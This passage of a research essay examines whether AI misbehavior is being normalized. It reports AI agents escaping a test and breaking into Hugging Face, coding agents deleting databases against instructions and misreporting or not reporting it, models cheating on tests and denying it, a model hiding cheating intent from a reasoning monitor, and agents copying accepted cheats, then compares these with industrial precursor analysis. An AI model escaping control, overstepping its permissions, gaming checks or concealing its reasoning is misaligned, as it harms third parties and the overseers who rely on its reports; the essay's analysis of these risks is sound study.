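The first official response came on 3 August, when the attorneys general of Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also asked it to stop advanced hacking tests until it could show that it was controlling them responsibly (Novaknown, 2026, *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena*). Alabama opened its own investigation on 24 August and issued a subpoena, which legally requires OpenAI to hand over information.

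The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining, so the Hugging Face incident may be only a small part of the investigation.

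Alabama is also relying on consumer protection law, which doesn't fit the incident well because the main victim was another company and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. A case under that law might have to depend on whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, rather than on whether staff should have stopped the test in June.

In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He also requested internal communications and the reasons for the leaders' decisions. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behavior. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that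 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.

OpenAI responded to the senators by pointing to its investigation and published report. The latest reports on these inquiries, from August to early October, describe them as open and mention no findings against the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline.

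### Who went rogue

In his letter, Hawley referred to "incidents of AI models going rogue". One objection to this language is that it shields management by making the agent the wrongdoer and leaving out the people who designed the test, turned off safeguards, read the alerts and resumed testing.

In a related argument, Lemieux and Abouzeid write that an AI system controls none of the conditions that produce its behavior, so any measure aimed at the model is really a duty of its developer. They also avoid the developers' term "misalignment" because it draws attention away from everyone outside the company, including the victims.

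Parts of OpenAI's explanation support the objection. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and lists impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other models astray, but no decision by a manager. The messages should not have been unexpected by July, because staff had seen them in May and June. OpenAI arranged for two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident independently, but asked them to study the models' behavior. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports Hawley's complaint that the two groups had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed.

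But treating an escape purely as a management failure can lead a company to overlook what the model did. OpenAI made this mistake when it repaired the server and then resumed testing on 7 July. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame. It based this partly on the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

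The word "rogue" also doesn't always shield managers from blame, since Hawley used it while calling OpenAI's leaders reckless. A fair description has to include what both the agents and the staff did. The agents broke into Hugging Face after people at OpenAI had seen them get out of bounds and had let the testing continue.

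## Whether AI misbehavior is being absorbed in the same way

Some writers think that developers, or the people around them, are already getting used to AI misbehavior. The break-in at Hugging Face alone can't show whether they are right, and the polls, incident counts and tests of 2026 only partly support their view.

### Reasons to expect absorption

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* compares AI laboratories with the organizations behind three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. At Three Mile Island, operators routinely handled small faults informally because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

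The paper argues that AI laboratories combine the conditions behind all three disasters. They compete hard, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Each model released without a disaster becomes a reason not to hold the next one to a higher standard, even though it is more capable. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. Developers also write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing did. Outsiders can't easily take over the testing, because people learn to judge the most powerful models mainly by building them.

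The paper concedes that resignations by safety researchers and revised safety policies could be signs of either learning or drift. It suggests telling the two apart by what prompts a company to change its policy. A company that is learning would change it when new safety information appears, while one whose standards are drifting would loosen it when a competitor gets ahead.

By this test, the rules OpenAI adopted after July 2026 look like a sign of learning, because they followed an incident and made it easier to stop work, though one set of revisions is limited evidence.

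The security researcher Johann Rehberger is more worried about the companies that use AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that these companies have begun to trust AI agents with important actions, although the models don't reliably follow instructions. An attacker can hide commands in a web page or email that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Usually nobody tries this and the agent works well, so over time the company stops checking what the agent does.

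Suppose one email in 10,000 contains such an attack, and an agent obeys half of the attacks it reads. After 1,000 emails there is a 95% chance that nothing has gone wrong, and the company may conclude that the agent is safe. After 100,000 emails the chance that nothing has gone wrong is below 1%. The early record is even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's record of safe flights, because every launch put the O-rings under pressure, while the agent may not have been attacked at all.

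Even a clear incident may change few minds. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, anyone who doubts the danger can see the event as a minor bug that engineers will soon patch. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and many people found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. A weak system's attempts to do harm will usually look clumsy, and Gwern thinks people will get used to them before a system becomes strong enough to succeed.

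*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". By August 2025, models had cheated on tests, lied to their developers and tried to escape from laboratory servers. People could dismiss each case as rare, contrived or role-play. The essay predicted that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape.

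### How an AI failure gets filed as something else

The public never learns that some failures were AI failures, because they look like problems companies already know how to handle. This has happened when coding agents, which write and run software, deleted live data.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit, a software company. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate customers' live databases from the copies they use for development.

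That December, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, interrupting it for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" and blamed overly broad permissions. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Railway, which hosted the data, recovered it and added a delay before such deletions take effect.

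All these repairs were sensible. Separate databases, narrower permissions and delayed deletion protect data from people as well as from AI, and would have helped the GitLab engineer who emptied the wrong database in 2017. But they don't address why an agent would ignore an instruction. Replit's agent did ignore one, which makes that case AI misbehavior. Kiro may have acted within its permissions, so Amazon's description could be fair.

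A company's records might list Replit's case as data loss, Amazon's as an access problem and PocketOS's as a leaked key. Someone who later searched those records for AI misbehavior would find none of them. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI similarly treated its own agents' takeover of a server as a security fault.

The agent may also fail to report what it did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone. In a real company, that team would probably have reported a missing file.

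### Why AI might get a stronger response

The essay for Yudkowsky and Soares's book was wrong about at least one escape, the Hugging Face incident, which was news around the world. It led to state and federal inquiries, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent another. But the agents had broken into a real company, and OpenAI's staff had let testing continue after earlier warnings, so an escape that harms nobody might still pass without much notice.

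Another argument is that AI will escape the usual pattern because it threatens everyone, including the people in power. Politicians can often wait for a disaster before they regulate an industry, because the first disaster is unlikely to kill them. A large enough AI catastrophe could kill them, and there might be no smaller one beforehand. Leaders who understood this would treat AI more like a possible war, much as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

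The argument depends on leaders believing that the danger is real, and abstract predictions persuade people less than events do. Leaders who are afraid may still fail to agree. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but each built thousands. A leader who fears AI may decide that the safest course is to develop it before a rival does.

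Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think an incident will work as a warning only if people already understand the danger. They have to know in advance what would count as evidence, recognize it quickly when it appears, and have some idea of what to do next. Without this preparation, people are likely to be confused, settle on the wrong explanation, or get used to the harm.

The public got a clear explanation of the July 2026 breach because OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Otherwise it might have seemed like one more breach by an unknown attacker, and even a well-informed public can't respond to an AI incident if it doesn't know AI was involved.

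### Public opinion before and after July

In June, before the incident, Landymore (2026) reported in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* on a Pew Research Center poll in which most American adults had a negative view of AI, although they were using it more than ever.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Americans' views of AI before and after the incident. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is weak evidence of how the incident affected opinion, because a break-in at a company most people had never heard of hardly affects their daily lives. In the same September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

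Other polls found growing concern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, and 61% were by September 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard about the same incidents, so if incidents alone had driven the change, both should have become more worried. People's politics or news sources probably affected how they interpreted the incidents.

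YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the same divide later that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

None of these polls isolates the effect of the July incident. The September polls came after several public warnings about AI that month, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* gives those warnings as the reason for its British poll. Still, worry about AI was high or rising two to three months after the incident. If the public had quickly got used to AI escapes, worry should have been falling.

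How people act on their worry is harder to interpret. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many Americans regularly ask AI about subjects such as health and budgeting, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week. Customers also mostly stay with companies after a breach. But continued use of AI doesn't prove complacency, because someone who thinks AI may be dangerous to humanity gains almost no safety by giving up a chatbot.

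Political demands may be a better measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. However, telling a pollster this requires no sacrifice, and Quinnipiac did not ask what people would give up for such standards. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), so much of the public concern may have little to do with AI misbehavior.

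### Counts, headlines and share prices

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says the growth partly reflects closer attention from journalists. He warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

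The count could also be misleading in the opposite direction. If journalists got bored with AI incidents and wrote about fewer of them, the total could fall while the incidents continued, and this sign of habituation would look like progress.

The number of news reports about each incident would be a better measure of attention. The database combines all the reports about one event into a single entry, so researchers could compare incidents of similar severity from different years and see whether the later ones received fewer reports. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and his colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort the entries by type of harm and severity. It would make this comparison easier, but they have not yet fully validated it.

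Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents from sites used by programmers and AI researchers. Of these, 622 describe destructive actions and 237 describe unauthorized access. Nobody has verified the events. A language model sorted the complaints and rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121) as severe.

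The share of severe incidents is probably too high for agents in general, because people seldom post publicly about trivial ones. The collection also doesn't include how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate an incident rate from it. Users who get used to an agent's bad habits may also stop complaining about them.

The results of formal tests also depend heavily on how carefully someone checks them. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models took a test of hacking skill. Earlier audits of the same test had found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis checked 1,518 attempts individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successes when the models had no instruction against it. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Different models and conditions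 explain part of this difference, but a developer relying on the earlier audits would have thought cheating was too rare to matter.

News coverage in the summer of 2026 did not obviously fade. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on tests of five models by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. According to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), the institute disclosed two weeks later that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests.

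Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article about that disclosure, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, has a headline in which agents "went 'rogue' again". "Again" could mean that such events were already becoming familiar, or that journalists had begun to connect them, which is how people come to see a pattern. A few headlines from one summer can't settle this. A stronger test will be how much coverage similar events get in a year or two.

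An event study of share prices isn't possible yet, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares in July 2026. Listed companies that own part of a developer are a poor substitute. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion, an incident that reduced the developer's value by 5% should lower the owner's share price by about 0.3%, which is too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

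### Whether developers put up with cheating

A developer that had got used to its models cheating would make little effort to reduce it from one model to the next. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lets outsiders check this. Agents work through 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which they cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them.

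The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such low rates would be surprising if every developer had come to accept cheating as normal for AI. Astra's results in OpenAI's simulated hacking tasks also suggest the company has worked on the problem.

Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the models may differ in size and purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that Google changed its standards.

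The total number of cheats can rise even as the cheating rate falls. If a developer cuts the rate from 8% to 0.8% while its customers give the model 20 times as many tasks, the number of cheats doubles. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) introduces Gray Swan's results with the question "The end of reward hacking?", which is too optimistic for this reason alone.

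The tracker also measures what models do, not whether people decide to tolerate it. Before the tracker existed, a developer could unknowingly release a model that cheated in most runs. Now that the figures are public, the same developer would have to ignore them or decide that the model is useful enough to release anyway. If the company set a limit on cheating before testing and delayed a release because a model exceeded it, that would be good evidence against habituation. Raising the limit with each new model would be evidence of normalization.

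### How AI misbehavior differs from a breach

Most of the harm from a breach falls on people whose data the company held, who may never learn which breach led to a theft. When a coding agent deletes a database, the customer that chose the agent usually suffers most and notices almost at once. That customer can complain, switch agents or restrict what the agent can do, so deletions should be harder to absorb than stolen records. The harm from an escape is an externality, like the harm from a breach. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the people and organizations that models attacked during the British institute's tests had not agreed to take part in those either. However, a company like Hugging Face can investigate and make its case in public much more easily than an individual whose records have leaked.

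A company that suffers a breach can blame a criminal and present itself partly as a victim. When an AI agent has misbehaved without an attacker, developers have blamed the user's permissions, the design of the test or the "rogue" model itself, although having only their own product to blame should make the incident harder to dismiss. Prompt injection does involve an attacker, so a company can treat it as an ordinary security problem even when the agent should never have obeyed the hidden command.

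AI models also change much faster than most of the systems that breaches expose. T-Mobile's customers could judge the company by several years of breaches on one gradually changing network. Gray Swan lists reports from 10 to 18 November 2026 on five new models. Frequent replacement may interrupt normalization, because staff have less time to get used to one model's faults. But it also makes a good record weaker evidence, because part of that record comes from a model that nobody uses any more. It also gives developers an excuse not to investigate a fault, because the next model may not have it.

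Training may be the most important difference. A breach that a company absorbs leaves a weakness in place, but when a developer rewards a cheat as a success during training, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The rise in unauthorized communication during one of OpenAI's training runs may be an example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks later cheated on unrelated ones.

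Training can also remove a fault from every copy of a model at once, which no company can do with its staff's habits. But it can hide the fault instead. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a second AI system to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalized the model in training for what this monitor found, the model continued to cheat under strong training pressure but stopped writing down its intention. A developer that saw fewer alerts afterwards could easily think it had solved the problem.

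### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested whether cheating can spread among agents the way it does in human groups. He ran 17 experiments and gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. He instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly.

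When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. He traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who read the sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it.

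When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying remained common even when the cheat was rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all were labeled as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

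He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors. Each network included one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the following three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but only to 12% when they posted warnings.

The timing of a warning mattered greatly in the smaller teams. When an honest agent warned the team while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. That acceptance resembles the precedent NASA set when it first accepted O-ring damage.

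The resemblance is limited, though. NASA's engineers came to believe that the damage was safe, and they followed their own rules. The agents broke a clear rule, often citing the earlier acceptance as their reason. Their behavior is closer to conformity, as when people litter where others already have, than to a group gradually redefining what is safe. The record also contained working code that passed an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why so many agents copied even a rejected cheat.

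The agents also had no lasting memory. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. An organization of people keeps its habits when one employee leaves, but here most of the habit disappeared with the conversation. It could last longer if agents kept the accepted cheat in a permanent shared record, or if a developer used it to train the next model, but Vaid did not test either.

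Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model he tested, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the task.

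These results are about agents, so they can't show that people at AI companies are getting used to misbehavior. But they do show that agents could get used to it even at a company whose staff keep high standards, if an automatic check accepts one agent's cheating and the other agents can see it. Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

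## Whether small failures warn of large ones

An organization that has survived many small failures has some evidence that small failures are harmless, but the same record can also be evidence that a disaster has become more likely.

### Twenty harmless faults in a year

Suppose a company thinks its system is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each fault has a 10% chance of becoming a disaster in a fragile system and a 0.1% chance in a robust one. The company therefore puts the chance that any one fault becomes a disaster at about 5%. It expects one fault a year, so it expects about one disaster every 20 years.

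Then 20 faults occur in a single year, all of them harmless. A robust system has a 98% chance of getting through 20 faults without a disaster (0.999²⁰), but a fragile one has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). Because the company started with even odds, the probability that its system is fragile falls to

0.122 / (0.122 + 0.980) ≈ 11%

The chance that the next fault becomes a disaster is now about 1.2%, down from 5%, so the company is right to worry less about each one. But if it keeps having 20 faults a year, it should expect about 0.24 disasters a year, almost five times as many as before. If the 20 harmless faults had come one a year over 20 years, it could expect only about 0.012 a year.

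Surviving the faults is good evidence about how severe they are, but their frequency is a separate reason for alarm because each fault is another chance of disaster. People who get used to the faults, like the participants who took more risks after a near miss, remember that nothing terrible happened and stop noticing how often they rely on a fault not becoming a disaster.

The result doesn't depend on starting with even odds. If a company was 99% sure its system was robust, its expected number of disasters would rise from about 0.002 a year to 0.022, a larger proportional increase than with even odds.

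A long enough record can make up for the higher frequency. After a second year with 20 harmless faults, the probability of fragility would fall to 1.5% and the expected number of disasters to about 0.05 a year, as before. But this works only if the system stays the same. If the company replaces it after the first year, and the old record is irrelevant to the new system, the probability of fragility returns to 50%. At 20 faults a year, the company should then expect about one disaster a year, which is the average of about two for a fragile system and almost none for a robust one.

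AI developers replace their models every few months. A new model usually has a lot in common with the last one, so the figure for its developer would be between the two figures. If there is an even chance that the old record still applies, the expected number is about 0.62.

A sudden rise in recorded faults can also come from better monitoring. The company may always have had 20 faults a year and only now be able to detect them. In that case the danger has not increased, and the years the company survived without noticing the faults are further evidence that the system is robust.

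The example also assumes that any small fault could become a disaster. If small faults and disasters have different causes, a company could have thousands of small faults without being any closer to a disaster.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, published an estimate that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. People often draw these figures as a triangle. Heinrich believed the minor injuries held the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Many safety managers concluded that if they reduced small accidents, serious ones would fall in proportion.

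Nobody can check Heinrich's estimate, because his research files have never been found. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that even the co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. They all had the same cause in the first edition, were "of the same kind" in the second, and also involved the same person in the third. Manuele points out that the estimate can't hold for many accidents, since a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor doesn't have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

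Heinrich also used "major" for any injury that an employer reported to its insurer, and most of these were not deaths or even broken bones. The triangle was therefore never an estimate of how many near misses come before a disaster.

Manuele's best evidence against the idea that serious accidents fall in proportion to small ones comes from insurance claims for injuries at work in the United States. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of claims costing $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as the number costing less than $2,000. Claims above $50,000 fell by about a fifth as much. The cost of a claim is an imperfect measure of how dangerous an accident was. Since large claims did fall, small accidents and serious ones may still be connected, but more weakly.

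In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mine operators must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, fires and gas explosions, even when nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore counted these as near misses.

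Yorio and Moore found that mines where somebody died had reported an average of 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours of work in the previous year, compared with 0.18 at other mines. The difference was proportionally much smaller for injuries that kept people off work or on restricted duties, at 3.62 compared with 1.70. After they allowed for the size of the mine and for other kinds of accident, each additional near miss raised the odds of a death the following year by about 2%, so 20 more would raise them by about half. Each permanently disabling injury raised the odds by 37%. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

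About three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. These could easily have killed someone, which may be why near misses predicted deaths when ordinary injuries did not. But the analysis did not control for the type of mine, and nearly half the mines were sand and gravel operations, which rarely have a roof that could fall. The greater danger of underground mines may therefore explain some of the link between near misses and deaths.

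Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between small accidents and deaths, and the results changed when they classified the injuries differently. They did not examine whether near misses and deaths had the same causes. Earlier studies they cite disagree about this. Wright and van der Schaaf found consistent causes for minor and serious events on British railways, whereas Saloniemi and Oksanen found that accidents of different severity had different causes.

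The disagreement makes more sense if only some small accidents share causes with disasters. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents can be a warning when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. A company that counts all its small failures together may therefore hide the few that warn of large ones.

### Good injury records before two disasters

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid overflowed into the pipes, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Contract workers at the site had just returned from a lunch to celebrate their excellent injury record, according to Insurance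 Journal.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining in July 2004. But spills and leaks from the refinery's equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Senior executives considered stepping in at Texas City but decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

Most workplace injuries come from things like slips and falls, and measures that prevent them, such as reminding people to hold the handrail, don't stop a tower from overflowing. Other small failures at the refinery were much more relevant to the explosion. The same vent stack had released flammable material eight times before. Staff reported five of these releases as environmental incidents and left the other three out of BP's databases. The company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.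 In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had also risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups.

Some people at the Texas City refinery had not got used to the danger. In a survey a few months before the explosion, workers said managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion listed the risk that the refinery would "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

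The CSB collected these warnings after the explosion, so we can't tell from them how many refineries had similar leaks and never exploded. But the earlier releases came from the same stack, and the high levels occurred in the same tower during the same procedure, so the refinery could have recognized them as precursors without knowing that an explosion would follow.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Executives had flown to the rig that day, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to lost working time. CSB investigator Cheryl MacKenzie said that the emphasis on injury data "obscures the bigger picture", as quoted in the CSB's *At the Time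 of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations*.

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, had a similar accident in the North Sea a few months before the one on that rig. The North Sea crew was slow to respond to signs of a kick, meaning that oil or gas was pushing its way into the well. Drilling mud and oil reached the rig floor, but nothing caught fire and the safety valves sealed the well. *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators*, a presentation of the CSB's early findings, states that Transocean wrote an advisory about the accident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon crew. The response to another kick, on 8 March 2010, was also slow. BP investigated it only as a geological problem, to lose less drilling time.

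BP and Transocean had a joint document that was supposed to combine their approaches to safety. It covered six personal safety issues and nothing about preventing a major accident, according to the CSB (2012). When the CSB presented its findings, Transocean said it was gratified that investigators had recognized its "ongoing commitment to personal safety" (Los Angeles Times, *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, 2012). BP said it had made substantial changes since the accident.

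After Texas City, the oil industry agreed on a standard for measuring the danger of fires, explosions and leaks separately from injuries. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the standard's four tiers of indicators. The first two are suitable for national public reporting, and the other two are for use inside each plant. The standard came out in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but it was for refineries and chemical plants rather than drilling rigs.

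### Which AI incidents are precursors

The large AI failures that people fear include a system escaping its developer's control and a system doing great damage while carrying out a task. Some incidents resemble these failures much more than others do.

| AI incident | Possible large failure | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and break into another company | An AI system spreads beyond its developer's control | Getting past barriers, using stolen credentials, avoiding notice |
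| A model cheats and hides its intention from a monitor | A model deceives its developer about something dangerous | Training that rewards the cheat and penalizes only what the monitor finds |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's database | An agent damages a power grid or hospital system | Too much access and an unreliable response to instructions |
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | Neither kind | Very little, unless somebody relies on the same model for critical decisions |
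| A person makes a deepfake | Neither kind, though it could contribute to large-scale fraud | A human user who intends the harm |

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest precursor, because the agents involved had already taken several of the steps a much more damaging escape would require. The database deletions are less clearly precursors. An agent that ignores an instruction not to delete something might also ignore an instruction not to shut down a pump, but the pump's operator would probably give the agent less freedom.

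The importance of ordinary reward hacking is harder to judge. If cheating spreads from one kind of task to others, as in the studies that Vaid cites, a model's tampering with its tests is a warning that it may also cheat on other kinds of tasks. But much cheating may come from badly designed tasks that reward it. A developer could then remove it by fixing those tasks, and it would be only weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

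Some small failures may also happen because a model isn't capable enough. A model that deletes the wrong file because it confused two folders should make this mistake less often as it gets more capable. A forecast based on its past mistakes would then be too pessimistic.

It would be more worrying if small failures became rarer just before a large one. This could happen if a capable system recognized tests and behaved well until it had a real chance of succeeding. The developer would then see an improving record, as BP did, though for a different reason. This is a serious objection to relying on small failures alone for warning. It is weaker for systems that are still getting caught, because each escape that staff notice is evidence of how the next one might work.

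Even when some incidents are precursors, a total count can hide a rise in them. Suppose a database records 600 deepfakes and 10 escapes in one year, and 300 deepfakes and 30 escapes in the next. The total falls by 46% while escapes triple. A government that judged AI safety by the total would repeat the mistake of the executives who looked at the injury rate in Texas City.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a harmless event

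Staff in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor program estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core, so the commission's records show the danger even in events that did no harm. The commission set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

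The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how the staff calculate the risk of core damage. If something happened to the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given whatever else was broken at the time. If a piece of safety equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over the time the equipment was out of order.

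Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power. It has two backup generators and an emergency pump that needs no electricity, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The core is in danger only if all three fail, which has a chance of one in a million. If one generator is already under repair when the power goes out, only two things have to fail, so the chance is one in 10,000. Suppose the remaining equipment works in both cases and nobody is hurt. The second event was still 100 times more likely to endanger the core.

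The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one if it is at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. As of its 2018 report, it had last identified one in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where several things had deteriorated at the same time.

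According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants sent in 165 event reports in 2024. The commission's staff screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24. Nine were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth.

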